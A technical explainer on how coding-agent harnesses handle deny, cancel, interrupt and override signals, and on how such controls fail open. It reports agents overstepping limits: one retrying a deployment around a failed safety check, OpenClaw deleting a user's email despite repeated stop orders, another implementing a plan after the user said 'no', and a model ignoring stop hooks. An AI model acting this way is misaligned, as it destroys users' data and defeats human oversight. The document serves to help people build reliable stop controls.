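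In any of the four compared products, the team could protect the table with a script that runs before a tool call and exits with code 2. This blocks the command but leaves the turn running. To help end the turn in Codex, the team could add a stop hook that returns `"continue": false` once someone has ordered a stop. This hook would override any other stop hook that would keep the agent working, but it could act only when the agent next tried to finish.

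### What "deny" does in Gemini CLI

The same answer can also have different effects within one product. In Gemini CLI, a hook vetoes an event by printing `"decision": "deny"` (or its alias, "block"). Google's *Hooks reference* describes a different effect for this decision at almost every event.

| Event | Effect of "deny" | Effect of `"continue": false` |
|---|---|---|
| BeforeAgent (a user has sent a prompt) | Blocks the turn and discards the prompt | Blocks the turn but keeps the prompt in the history |
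| BeforeModel (the harness is about to call the model) | Blocks the request and aborts the turn | Not listed for this event |
| AfterModel (model output has arrived) | Discards the output and blocks the turn | Ends the agent loop |
| BeforeTool (a tool is about to run) | Sends the model an error and continues the turn | Ends the agent loop |
| AfterTool (a tool has run) | Hides the result and continues the turn | Ends the agent loop |
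| AfterAgent (the model has given its final response) | Rejects the response and forces a retry | Stops the session without a retry |

A denial at BeforeModel or AfterModel stops the turn. After a denial at a tool event, the turn continues. A denial at AfterAgent starts another round of work.

When a hook blocks at AfterTool, the tool has already run, and the model receives the hook's reason in place of the real result. If the tool sent a payment and the reason is only "Denied by policy", the model could treat the payment as failed and send it again. In Claude Code, a block at the corresponding event leaves the original result visible next to the reason, so this mistake is less likely.

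Google's *Gemini CLI hooks*, an overview of the same system, describes exit code 2 as aborting the target action ("tool, turn, or stop") and recommends it for script failures. That makes sense before a tool call, where the check then fails closed. In a script attached to AfterAgent, however, it would make the agent retry because of a fault in the hook, the outcome Anthropic's exception prevents.

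An extra line of output can also cancel a denial. In Gemini CLI, the script's output must contain only JSON, a structured text format. If the script first prints a line such as "checking command", the harness can't parse the output. It then allows the action and shows the user the whole output as a message, so the user could see the word "deny" while the command runs.

### A rejection without a reason in Azure SRE Agent

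Between May and November 2026, Microsoft changed what happens when a stop hook rejects an agent's response without giving a reason. In May, *Agent hooks in Azure SRE Agent* warned that the harness would treat such a rejection as approval and let the agent stop. A hook written to reject unfinished work would therefore accept it if the developer left out the reason field.

By November, the effect had reversed. According to Microsoft, the agent now keeps running and receives a placeholder such as "Blocked by hook", so it does another round of work without being told what was wrong. The old behavior remains in one case. If a script gives a reason that contains only spaces, the harness drops the reason and lets the agent stop, which Microsoft calls a known defect.

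Before this change, in May, a faulty script that rejected every response without giving a reason had no effect. In November, the same script could keep the agent working until its turn budget ran out. Azure's limit on repeated rejections covers only hooks that query a language model, not scripts.

Microsoft's own sample script also changed. Both versions require the agent to end its response with "Task complete." The May version rejected any response without that phrase, however many times the agent tried. The November version also checks the current turn against the maximum and lets the agent stop without the phrase when the turns have nearly run out. With a maximum of 50 turns, it does this at turn 49.

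A hook can also fail to block an action because it uses the wrong field or value. Azure hooks return a field named `ok`, but scripts may still use an older `decision` field, which overrides `ok`. The only `decision` value that has any effect is "block", so a script that prints `{"ok": false, "decision": "deny"}`, using the Gemini CLI term, lets the action through. Hooks that query a language model must use `ok`. If one returns `{"decision": "block"}`, the harness treats the answer as malformed and allows the action.

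### Hooks that never run

A hook can also be skipped without having failed. If developers leave out the pattern that selects which tools a hook applies to, Claude Code and Codex apply the hook to every tool it can intercept. In Azure SRE Agent, a PreToolUse hook without a pattern matches no tools, so it never runs.

Codex skips several kinds of hooks that Claude Code would run. As of May 2026, it reads the configuration of hooks that query a model or start a subagent, but it doesn't run them. It also skips scripts set to run in the background. If someone edits the definition of a hook that isn't managed by an administrator, Codex skips the hook until a person reviews and trusts the new version. Even trusted hooks don't cover every action. OpenAI says that PreToolUse catches only simple shell calls and misses web searches, and that the agent can often do equivalent work through another tool.

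Time limits can cause a similar problem. Claude Code, Codex and Azure SRE Agent measure them in seconds, but Gemini CLI uses milliseconds. A limit of 30 copied from one of the others gives a Gemini CLI hook 30 milliseconds, which is too short for many scripts to finish.

A fail-closed setting doesn't help when the harness skips a hook, because the hook never starts and so never fails. A developer can test for this by asking the agent to run a harmless command that the hook should block and checking whether the command runs.

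## Refusing one action without ending the run

When a hook refuses a tool call, the harness still has to give the model something in place of the result. In most products, it sends the model an error message and calls it again, so the agent keeps running and can use the refusal to decide what to do next.

### What happens after a denial

In the earlier example, a script keeps the agent from deleting a build folder with `rm`. If the script blocks the command by exiting with code 2, the model receives an error that also includes the names of the event, the tool and the script, according to Anthropic. The model might then continue with another part of the job, ask the programmer a question, or finish by reporting that the folder is still there.

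The model also receives missing-file errors and failed tests as tool call results. Coding agents are useful largely because they try again after such errors. A refusal that arrives as an error encourages them to try again too.

Claude Code distinguishes refusals from failures. Its PostToolUseFailure hooks run only if a tool starts and then fails, so a developer who uses them to count errors will miss every denial.

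The wording of the denial can steer the agent. Anthropic lists "reject" and "suggest alternative" as separate ways to answer a permission request, but the harness receives both as a denial with a message. In Anthropic's example of suggesting an alternative, the program blocks a deletion and tells the model that the user would rather compress the files into an archive. For a complete change of direction, Anthropic recommends sending the agent a new instruction instead.

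### Why "deny" doesn't stop the agent

A person who clicks "Deny" intending to stop everything has refused only one call, and the model may try another way to do the same thing. If the person then leaves the desk, the agent may keep editing files for as long as its other permissions allow.

Some dialogs make it clear that refusing an action won't end the run. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent researches a task and proposes a plan before it edits anything. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the option to reject the plan is labeled "No, keep planning". In auto mode, a prompt appears the first time the agent tries to read a file outside its working folders. The person can keep allowing such reads, block them from now on, or have the harness ask again next time. Anthropic notes that the agent keeps working whatever the answer. The agent usually also continues after a person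 clicks a button labeled only "Deny", but this isn't clear from the label.

A plain denial also covers only that one call. A person can set a broader limit in auto mode, where a second model, the classifier, reviews most actions that could change something. If the person types "don't push", the classifier blocks matching actions until the person lifts the restriction. But the restriction exists only in the conversation, so it can disappear when the harness condenses the conversation. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which is stored in the settings and applies in every permission mode.

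Letting the turn continue after a refusal makes sense because someone who refuses one command often wants the rest of the job done, and because an automatic check that ended the run at every refusal would stop the job at each false alarm. But if an interface offers only refusals that let the turn continue, a person who wants the agent to stop entirely can't say so when refusing a command.

### What agents do next

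In its announcements, Anthropic expects an agent to keep working after a denial. *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a block as "redirecting Claude to take a different approach". *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* adds that the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for approval. According to the documentation for agent-webkit, a small toolkit for building agent interfaces, the model will typically apologize and try something else after a denial.

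These are developers' descriptions, and words like "usually" don't establish how often agents stop, ask or try another way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that a customer's team found an auto mode denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026. If every denial had ended the run, about one session in ten would have ended early.

Anthropic presents the figure as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing down legitimate tasks. The evidence is weak because a count of denials doesn't distinguish correct blocks from false alarms. The count also doesn't show what the agents did after a denial.

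At least some refused agents keep pursuing the refused goal. In an engineering account of auto mode, Anthropic describes an agent whose deployment command failed a safety check and which then tried to deploy without the check. The classifier blocked the second attempt. This is a single case, but it shows why an overseer can't assume that an agent will stop trying after the first refusal.

### Denials that also end the turn

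Several products let an overseer stop the agent when denying an action. When a Claude Code hook answers a permission request with "deny", it can add two fields: `message`, which gives the model the reason, and `interrupt`, which stops the agent if set to true. According to Tessl's copy of early documentation for Anthropic's toolkit, `interrupt` defaults to false, so a denial leaves the agent running unless the developer changes it.

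Letta has the same field, and so does Qoder, another coding agent. According to Qoder's documentation, the agent can use the reason for a denial to choose another approach, while `interrupt: true` stops the entire task. Qoder offers the field in its JavaScript and Python toolkits but not in the equivalent Java object, so a Java program has to end the task some other way.

An interface can present this choice as two buttons, so the person using it doesn't need to know about events or fields. In agent-webkit's sample code, the buttons are labeled "Deny" and "Stop". Both refuse the tool call, but "Stop" also sets `interrupt: true`. In the sample, "Stop" is meant for cases where the wrong tool call is an early sign that the agent has misread the task.

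As of May 2026, OpenAI told developers not to return the `interrupt` field from a Codex permission hook, because Codex reserves it for future use and fails closed if it appears. The refused action stays blocked, but a developer who copies the hook from Claude Code can't rely on `interrupt` to end the turn.

A PreToolUse hook in Claude Code can also return "defer", which ends the turn with the tool call still pending instead of refusing or allowing it. A program that runs Claude Code can then put the question to a person in its own interface and resume the session later. By default, the session stays on disk for 30 days.

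"Defer" works only in non-interactive runs, and only when the model has made a single tool call. In an interactive session, the harness logs a warning and ignores the hook's answer. If the model has made several calls at once, the deferred call goes to the ordinary permission checks, which may allow it. A developer who needs to prevent the action should therefore use "deny".

### Permission to try again

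When auto mode denies a tool call, Claude Code runs any PermissionDenied hooks. If a hook returns `retry: true`, the harness adds a message that the model may try the call again. The original denial stands, and the tool hasn't run.

The event doesn't occur when a person refuses a call manually, a PreToolUse hook blocks it, or a deny rule matches it, so a retry hook can't allow a retry after a person refuses. The harness also ignores `retry: true` if the classifier produced no verdict, for example because the harness couldn't parse its output. In that case, the rejection message already includes instructions on whether to retry later or move on.

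A person can also reopen a denied action. Claude Code lists most auto mode denials under a "Recently denied" tab, where pressing `r` retries the action with manual approval. Here the person decides, whereas the hook's `retry` field only signals that the model may make another request.

In most sessions, the hook receives the name of the rule that the action broke, such as "[Data Exfiltration]". The model usually receives only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", which does little to help it choose an acceptable alternative.

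Denying a call to the SubagentHandback tool to stop a subagent first causes more attempts, the opposite of a denial's usual effect. In auto mode, some subagents use this tool to deliver their reports to the main conversation. If a PreToolUse hook denies the call, the harness sends the subagent a message that its report wasn't delivered and that it should call the tool again. The harness does this up to three times. If the hook keeps denying the call, the subagent ends without delivering a report through the tool, and the waiting conversation gets a note about it.

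### Limits on repeated denials

An agent that receives one denial after another may be stuck, or the classifier may be wrong about what the task requires. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code's auto mode pauses and the harness starts asking a person for approval again. Developers can't change these thresholds.

Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the total. If the classifier blocks every second action, starting with the first, the agent never has more than one block in a row. It still reaches its 20th block on its 39th action, and the harness then turns to a person. The limit on stop hooks doesn't include a total count.

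When a person approves the action in the prompt, auto mode also resumes, and the classifier goes back to deciding on later actions. The total block count resets to zero only when the 20-block limit causes the pause, so a long session can reach that limit more than once.

Sometimes a safety check separate from auto mode refuses the classifier's own request, so the classifier can't judge the action. The harness then denies the action but doesn't add the denial to either total. It also shows no notification and leaves the action off the "Recently denied" list, so the person may not know about the denial.

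These limits alone give no protection when nobody can answer a permission prompt, as when a developer runs Claude Code non-interactively without a tool for handling such prompts. According to Anthropic, the action then doesn't run, but the harness lets the agent keep working. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a third-party summary, states instead that repeated blocks abort such a session. Anthropic's own documentation is the better guide to current behavior, so a team whose scripts rely on the summary would wrongly expect repeated blocks to stop the run.

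A developer who wants unattended runs to end after repeated denials has to build that limit. A PermissionDenied hook can't end the run, but it can record each denial in a file. A PreToolUse hook can then read the file and return `"continue": false` once the count exceeds the limit.

| Overseer's response | The refused action | What happens to the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Plain denial | Doesn't run | Continues, and the model plans the next step |
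| Denial with `interrupt: true` | Doesn't run | Ends |
| "Defer" in a non-interactive run with one tool call | Stays pending | Ends, and a program can resume it |
| Auto mode denial, then `retry: true` | Doesn't run, but the model may request it again | Continues |
| Auto mode limit reached, with a person available | Needs the person's approval | Waits for the person |
| Auto mode limit reached, with nobody to ask | Doesn't run | Continues |

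### Accept, decline and cancel

The questions so far come from the harness and concern whether a tool may run. A tool can also request input from the user while it is running. Many agents use outside tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. A server might need a username or a project key partway through a tool call, and its request for this input is called an elicitation.

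The Model Context Protocol (MCP) allows three responses. "Accept" means the user approved the request and, if it was a form, submitted the data. "Decline" means the user explicitly refused, for example by clicking "Reject" or "No". "Cancel" means the user dismissed the interaction without choosing. This last definition comes from the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to editors and other programs, which adopts its response actions from MCP's July 2026 specification.

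This explains why Claude Code's dialog sends different responses for what may feel like the same refusal. Clicking Decline sends "decline" because the user has chosen an answer, while pressing Esc sends "cancel" because the user has closed the dialog without choosing one. Esc interrupts the agent elsewhere in Claude Code, but a user who presses it in this dialog to halt everything tells the server they haven't answered.

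The difference between "decline" and "cancel" matters if the server treats them differently. The protocol's official Python toolkit makes that easy by giving the server a separate type of result for each response, and only the accepted type carries data. A server can treat the question as settled after "decline", but it could reasonably ask again later if the response was "cancel".

Some developers interpret "cancel" more strongly. The documentation for AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, describes it as "User cancelled the operation entirely". Sample code for Excessibility, a small software library, asks the user whether to fix five issues it has found. The tool returns a normal result with the status "declined" if the user declines, but an error if the user cancels.

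A user who presses Esc just to read the text behind the dialog might therefore make the whole operation fail on one server and see the same question again on another. The Agent Client Protocol requires agents to handle both "decline" and "cancel" safely, by falling back, retrying or failing the operation. It also requires them to treat any response they don't recognize as "cancel". Neither response is an instruction for the harness to end the agent's turn.

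### When a hook replaces the user's answer

In Claude Code, an ElicitationResult hook runs after the user answers an elicitation and before the answer reaches the server, so a developer can use it to correct or withhold the answer. In Anthropic's example, a server asks for a username, the user types "alice", and the hook changes it to "alice@example.com".

The hook also runs when the user declines or cancels, and the action it returns replaces the user's. Suppose a developer writes the hook to add "@example.com" to the username and return "accept" every time. If the server requests a username and the user clicks Decline, the hook receives "decline" with no username but returns "accept" with the value "@example.com", so the server receives an acceptance even though the user refused.

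People would probably notice the mistake from a malformed username, but they might miss it if the hook returned a fixed answer. Excessibility's sample tool starts making fixes when it receives "accept" with `approved` set to true. If a team's hook always returned that answer, the tool would make the fixes even after the user clicked Decline, and nothing in the server's data would show that the user had refused.

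Anthropic warns about this, and its sample script guards against it by first checking whether the user's action was "accept". If it wasn't, the script prints nothing, and the refusal goes through unchanged.

Claude Code usually gives refusals priority. If several PreToolUse hooks disagree about a tool call, "deny" takes precedence over any other decision, and a hook's approval can't override a matching deny rule. But with ElicitationResult, the last hook to run can change a person's refusal to an acceptance.

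Permission requests can have a related problem. When an application shows these requests in its own interface, Claude Code runs its PermissionRequest hooks at the same time, and the first decision applies, whether it comes from a hook or the person. A hook can therefore allow the call before the person selects "Deny".

A hook that withholds a user's answer from the server also has to return "decline" rather than "cancel". If it returns "decline", the server doesn't receive the values the user submitted, but "cancel" is sent along with those values. A developer who chose "cancel" to keep a mistyped password from leaving the machine would still send it to the server.

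From version 2.1.105 until a fix in 2.1.284, Claude Code ignored `"decision": "block"` from hooks for both elicitation events. If a hook relied on this field to withhold a user's answer, the answer still went to the server.

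## What cancel, interrupt and override end, and what they leave running

Canceling an elicitation closes a question, and the agent keeps working. Elsewhere, "cancel" can end a request, a turn or a whole task. It can also keep something running, as when the Linux command `shutdown -c` cancels a pending shutdown and the computer stays on. "Interrupt" and "override" vary in the same way.

### What "cancel" applies to

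In Claude Code, typing `/goal cancel` removes a goal, which lets the agent stop when it next finishes. Canceling a scheduled prompt prevents later work but doesn't affect the current turn. Canceling the turn ends the current work but leaves the schedule in place.

A model can also cancel its own next round of work. Claude Code's `/loop` command runs a prompt repeatedly, and if the programmer gives no interval, then after each round the model picks a delay of one minute to one hour. According to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, the model ends such a loop by calling a scheduling tool with `stop: true`, which cancels the pending wake-up. If the model neither ends the loop nor picks a delay, the harness schedules one more round about 20 minutes later. The loop ends if the model doesn't reschedule in that round either.

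### Cancellation in three protocols

When one program cancels another program's work, the second program has to cooperate. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the Agent Client Protocol (ACP) and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets one agent delegate work to another, each handle this differently.

| | MCP | A2A | ACP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the sender cancels | One request, such as a tool call | One delegated task | One turn |
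| What the receiver should do | Stop and send no reply | Try to cancel the task | Stop model and tool calls as soon as possible |
| Can the work finish anyway? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agent can't stop it in time |
| What the sender learns | Nothing | The task's new state, or an error | That the turn ended as canceled |

In MCP's November 2025 specification, a cancellation is a one-way notice that identifies the request to cancel. Dropping the connection doesn't count as a cancellation. The receiver may ignore the notice if it doesn't recognize the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it. If an agent cancels a tool call that is deleting 500 database rows, the server may still delete all 500. The agent should ignore any result that arrives afterward, so it can't tell from the protocol whether the rows still exist.

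That version of MCP also has an experimental type of long-running task with its own cancel request. The receiver should try to stop the work and must mark the task as canceled before it replies. The task keeps that status even if the work later finishes, so "canceled" in a task list doesn't mean the work stopped.

A2A's specification requires the receiving agent to attempt the cancellation but doesn't guarantee success. The sender gets back either the task with its current state or an error, for example if the task has already finished.

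ACP requires the clearest confirmation. After canceling a turn, the editor must answer any open permission requests as canceled, so that no dialog is left waiting. The agent may still send updates while it shuts down its work, and must then answer the original prompt with the stop reason `cancelled`. Canceling ends only that turn, and the session stays open for the next prompt.

### What Escape and Ctrl+C do in Claude Code

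Pressing Escape in Claude Code stops the current response or tool call. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Interactive mode* notes that Claude keeps the work done so far, so if the agent has edited two of five files, both edits remain.

Stop hooks can't block a user interrupt, but this applies only to the interrupted turn. If a queued message then starts a new turn, the stop hook runs when that turn ends and can keep the agent running.

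Anthropic states that canceling a running tool doesn't trigger the hook for failed tool calls either, and the hook for successful calls doesn't apply. A team that logs every action through hooks will have a record that an interrupted command started, but not of how it ended. Escape also immediately cancels any PostToolUse hook that is running, such as one that formats a file after an edit.

The effect of Ctrl+C depends on when it is pressed. It cancels the current input or the model's response, according to Anthropic's May 2026 list of shortcuts, and Anthropic's quick-reference sheet adds that it exits the program if the prompt is empty. If a user is attached to a background session and the agent is idle, pressing Ctrl+C twice on an empty prompt only detaches the user. A self-paced loop in that session keeps running and starts its next round on schedule. Anthropic tells users who want to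 end the loop to press Escape before detaching.

The same key can also have different effects in the command-line version of Devin, Cognition's coding agent. According to Cognition, Escape or Ctrl+C interrupts a working agent. But if the person is viewing a subagent, both keys only return to the list of subagents, and `x` cancels the subagent.

A third Claude Code shortcut, Ctrl+Enter, sends queued messages immediately. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode* (November 2026 version), if the agent is running a shell command or a subagent, that work usually moves to the background and continues while the model reads the messages. Before version 2.1.281, the same key interrupted the turn. A programmer who sees a deployment start might type "don't deploy" and press Ctrl+Enter. In the current version, the deployment continues in the background unless the model stops it.

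### What can outlive the turn

Suppose the agent is running the tests for auth.ts when the programmer presses Escape. The agent has started a development server in the background. The programmer has queued the message "also update the changelog", and a scheduled prompt to check the build came due a minute ago.

Pressing Escape stops the test run, but the harness immediately sends the queued message and the agent starts working again. The scheduled prompt can start only when the agent is idle, so ending the turn brings it closer to starting. The development server keeps running.

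| Work that may remain | What happens after Escape | How to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Queued messages | The harness sends them right away | Press Up before Escape to take them back |
| Background commands | They keep running | Stop them from `/tasks` or exit Claude Code |
| Background subagents | They keep running | Press Ctrl+X Ctrl+K twice within three seconds |
| A self-paced loop waiting for its next round | The harness cancels the wake-up | Escape is enough |
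| Other scheduled prompts | They stay scheduled | Ask the agent to delete them |

Queued shell commands are harder to withdraw. A programmer can queue one by typing an exclamation mark before it, and the harness holds it until the turn ends. According to Anthropic, pressing Escape ends the turn and sends whatever is queued, so the command would run next. The programmer can withdraw a queued command only if the input box is empty and nothing else is in the queue.

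A command can also move to the background without anyone asking for it. According to Anthropic, a command that runs past its time limit normally continues in the background, unless it begins with `sleep` or the user has turned off background work for the session. Background commands have no time limit in a local interactive session, but in an unattended run the harness stops them when they reach a time limit.

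Whether Escape stops a subagent depends on how the subagent started. A foreground subagent runs as a tool call of the main agent, so Escape interrupts it. Any background commands it started end with it. Stopping a background subagent requires the separate shortcut.

An agent that reaches the usage limit on a claude.ai plan can also look stopped, but Claude Code can pause the task and resume it when the limit resets. If the computer was asleep for more than about 30 minutes when the limit reset, Claude Code waits for someone to press Enter.

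Exiting Claude Code ends more than pressing Escape does. Background commands stop, and scheduled prompts no longer run because the session has closed. Resuming the session later restores most scheduled prompts that haven't expired. Moving the session to the background keeps both the commands and the scheduled prompts running.

### Who overrides what

"Override" means that one decision replaces another, but it doesn't reveal whether the agent will do more or less.

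| Who or what overrides | The decision it replaces | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A person presses Escape | The model's next step | The turn ends |
| A person approves an action that auto mode denied | The classifier's denial | The action can run |
| Claude Code's limit of eight continuations | A stop hook's veto | The turn ends |
| A continuation request in InstructorPHP | A signal to stop | The loop continues |

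A log entry such as "stop overridden" could mean that the agent is still running, while "block overridden" could mean that it has just stopped.

InstructorPHP, a toolkit for building agents in the PHP programming language, makes continuation an explicit override. InstructorPHP's *Stop Conditions* sets out four tests that the harness applies in order at the end of each step:

1. If there is a stop signal and no continuation override, stop.
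2. If there is a continuation override, continue.
3. If the model has requested tool calls, continue.
4. Otherwise, stop.

Suppose a developer limits an agent to ten steps. After the tenth step, a hook adds the signal "Step limit reached: 10/10". With no override, the first test ends the loop, even if the model has requested another tool call. If another hook overrides the signal by requesting a continuation, the first test fails and the second keeps the loop running, even though the stop signal is still there.

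The override also applies when nobody has sent a stop signal. If the model gives its final answer without a tool call, the fourth test would normally end the loop. With an override active, the second test takes effect first and the loop keeps running, as it does after an inverted veto.

Each stop signal has a priority. Errors rank highest, and a user's cancellation ranks the same as reaching the step limit. These priorities determine which reason counts as the most authoritative, but they don't affect the four tests. A continuation override suppresses an error or a user's cancellation just as it suppresses a step limit.

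InstructorPHP's sample code could accidentally keep an agent running after a user presses a stop button. The sample hook is supposed to summarize the conversation and request a continuation when the agent reaches a step limit. A comment in the code describes a check for that limit, but the code only checks whether there is any stop signal, so it could handle the user's stop as if it were a step limit.

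The toolkit's documentation warns that an override can create an infinite loop if the condition that triggered it persists. The sample also runs this risk, because summarizing shortens the conversation but doesn't reduce the number of steps taken. Unless something resets the counter, the count still exceeds the limit after step 11, so the first hook signals a stop again and the second overrides it again.

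Even without an override, InstructorPHP doesn't stop a model call or tool that is already running when a user cancels. It checks for cancellation only before the run and before each step. If a tool takes two minutes to delete a set of files and the user cancels after ten seconds, the tool can still delete all of them.

### The OpenClaw inbox incident

On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted on X that an AI agent had deleted much of her email while she tried to stop it. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own computers and control through chat apps. Yue ran it on a Mac mini and was messaging it from her phone.

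Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's account and described her screenshots. Yue had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she told it to. The agent started deleting anyway. A comment in one of its commands described a "Nuclear option" of trashing everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Another comment read "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

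At 6:00 p.m., Yue asked what the agent was doing. She typed "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. Yue wrote that she had to run to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she later told the agent that it hadn't stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host".

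Accounts differ on how many emails Yue lost. Çıtak (2026) reported more than 200, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported hundreds. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, wrote that the agents had deleted her entire inbox. That is probably an exaggeration, because the command in the screenshot excluded newer mail and the messages on the list. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails, which understates what Yue described.

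Afterward, the agent acknowledged that it had violated her instruction and apologized. It also reported saving a rule to its memory to show a plan and get approval before acting.

### Why the agent lost the instruction

Yue blamed compaction, the step in which a harness condenses a long conversation to fit the model's limits. She had tested the same workflow for weeks on a small "toy" inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, and she believed the summary had dropped her instruction to wait.

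This is plausible. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that a large inbox fills the same limited space as the chat, so the harness has to condense the conversation. An instruction saved in the agent's memory file would have been safer than one given only in chat.

But Yue, who called the incident a "rookie mistake", wasn't certain that compaction was the whole cause. When another user suggested that the agent might have had standing instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed one.

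### Why typing "stop" didn't work

Compaction doesn't explain why the agent kept going after 6:01, because Yue's orders to stop were new messages. The explanation depends on how OpenClaw handled them.

OpenClaw's harness checks incoming messages for certain words and ends the run itself when it finds one. The code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the check previously accepted only `/stop` or a message consisting entirely of one of six words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". It ignored capitalization, but any extra word prevented a match. None of Yue's three orders matched, so the harness would have treated each one as ordinary chat under the earlier code.

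According to Tom's Hardware, readers pointed out to Yue that a message containing only "stop" would have matched. "Stop!" would not have matched because the old code didn't remove punctuation. The project's tests checked that "stop please" would not end a run.

An ordinary message sent during a run may not reach the model right away. OpenClaw has several modes for handling such messages, which OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes as of July 2026:

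| Mode | What happens to a message sent during a run |
|---|---|
| `steer` | The model receives it after the current tool calls finish |
| `followup` | It waits for a later turn, after the run ends |
| `collect` | It waits for the run to end and joins other waiting messages in one new turn |
| `interrupt` | The harness ends the run and starts a new one with the latest message |

OpenClaw changed the default to `steer` at the end of April 2026. In February, the default was still `collect`. If Yue hadn't changed it, her messages would have waited in the queue while the agent deleted her email, reaching the model only after the run ended.

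Many reports said that Yue's agent ignored her orders. The model may not have received them, or her settings may have let them through and the model continued anyway. Her posts don't show which happened, because they don't give her version of OpenClaw or its queue mode.

Steering might not have saved the emails either. It doesn't interrupt a running tool, and the comment about looping suggests a single command was deleting messages in batches. If so, the model would have received "Do not do that" only after the command finished. In `interrupt` mode, her first question at 6:00 would have ended the run, but the harness would then have started a new one to answer it.

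OpenClaw expanded the list almost immediately. The code change added phrases such as "please stop" and "stop the agent", along with two of Yue's messages, and allowed punctuation after them. The release notes for version 2026.2.24-beta.1, from OpenClaw (2026), also list the exact phrase "do not do that" and stop words in other languages, so all three of her orders would now end a run.

The check still requires the whole message to match a listed phrase. "Stop deleting my emails" isn't among the phrases in the code change, so it would go to the model as ordinary chat. If any message containing "stop" ended the run, a request to "stop the newsletter from arriving" would end it. Even the short list can end a run the user wanted to continue, since someone who types "wait" may only want a moment to think.

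### Messages and signals

A plain "stop" would have traveled through the same chat app as Yue's orders, but the harness would have recognized it as a command and ended the run, whatever the model would have done next. Her orders were ordinary messages, which work only if the model receives them, interprets them as orders to stop and makes no further tool calls. When Yue killed the processes, the operating system ended the harness itself.

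| Way to stop the agent | What has to act | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary message | The model | It waits in a queue, or the model continues anyway |
| An exact stop phrase in OpenClaw | The harness | A small change in wording makes it an ordinary message |
| A cancellation in InstructorPHP | The harness, between steps | A running tool finishes first, or a hook overrides the signal |
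| Escape in Claude Code | The harness | Queued messages start the agent again |
| Killing the processes | The operating system | The person may not have access to the computer, or another program may restart the agent |

A signal to the harness is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model's interpretation, but its effect still depends on how developers built the harness. OpenClaw and Claude Code treat queued messages in opposite ways. When a person presses Escape or types `/stop`, OpenClaw first cancels the queued messages that the person has authority over, then ends the active run, so that a queued message can't start new work in a half-stopped session. Claude Code sends the queued messages as soon as Escape ends the turn.

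OpenClaw's `/stop` also ends any subagents that the run started, and the reply includes how many it stopped. According to OpenClaw's documentation on background processes, `/stop` cancels the request's shell commands too, waits for them to shut down, and reports if it can't confirm that they did.

Killing the processes doesn't withdraw requests the agent has already sent to other computers. If an email service has accepted a request to delete 100 messages, it can finish deleting them after the agent has stopped.

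## How models read an unclear order to stop, and how they should

Summer Yue's messages to OpenClaw may have waited in a queue while the agent worked, so her case doesn't show how the model would have interpreted them. In two cases from the spring of 2026, the text did reach the model, and the agent still did the opposite of what was intended. One agent started work after a person told it "no", and the other tried to stop after a hook sent it an instruction to continue.

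### The agent that asked first and went ahead anyway

In March 2026, bretonium posted an exchange with a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 (*Shall i implement it?*). The agent asked whether to implement the plan it had prepared. When bretonium answered "no", the agent went ahead.

When another user suggested that an earlier instruction might explain this, bretonium linked an export of the whole session, including the model's reasoning. The model first read "no" as an objection to the question itself, as in "just do it, stop asking". It then took a notice from the harness as confirmation. The notice said "Your operational mode has changed from plan to build" and added that the agent was no longer in read-only mode.

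The harness was OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. According to its documentation, build mode enables every tool, while plan mode disables the tools that modify files. Whether or not bretonium meant to change the mode, the harness signaled to the model that it could now edit files just as the user was telling it not to.

However, the notice only gave the agent permission to edit files. The source code of tidev, another coding tool, contains the same two sentences and adds that the model is "permitted to make file changes". An agent with that permission still needs a request, and bretonium had just declined to make one.

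Some users blamed bretonium for replying at all, since anyone who wants nothing done can leave the question unanswered. They had a point, because the harness calls the model after every message and the model has to produce some output. But an output with no tool call ends the turn, so the model could have acknowledged the message in one line and stopped.

If the session had still been in plan mode, the same misreading would have done less damage, because OpenCode would have kept the file tools disabled. Claude Code's plan mode offered less protection. *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025) found that it worked mainly through text in the prompt and left the editing tools available.

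### Stop hooks that the model disregarded

A developer reported the opposite failure a month later. EarlyTerms' *Stop Hook* (2026) dates the report, a discussion on the forum Hacker News titled "Tell HN: Claude 4.7 is ignoring stop hooks", to April 24, 2026. The developer had written a stop hook that blocked the end of a turn if the agent had edited source files without running the tests afterward. The developer said the model apologized and promised to follow the hook, then disregarded it again a few turns later.

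EarlyTerms concludes that such hooks are only advisory. This is half right, because the harness forces an extra round of work but doesn't control what the model does in it.

The hook's wording may have contributed. Its message began "MANDATORY TESTING REQUIREMENT VIOLATED" and included an order to run the tests immediately. Anthropic recommends using factual statements, such as "The deployment target is production", for text that hooks add to a conversation. Text that looks like a system command from outside the conversation can trigger Claude's defenses against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file for the agent to find. Claude then shows the text to the user instead of treating it as context.

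Anthropic gives this advice for the `additionalContext` field, so applying it to the reason for a block is an inference. The developer could have followed it by writing: "Source files changed after the last test run. The turn can end once the tests pass."

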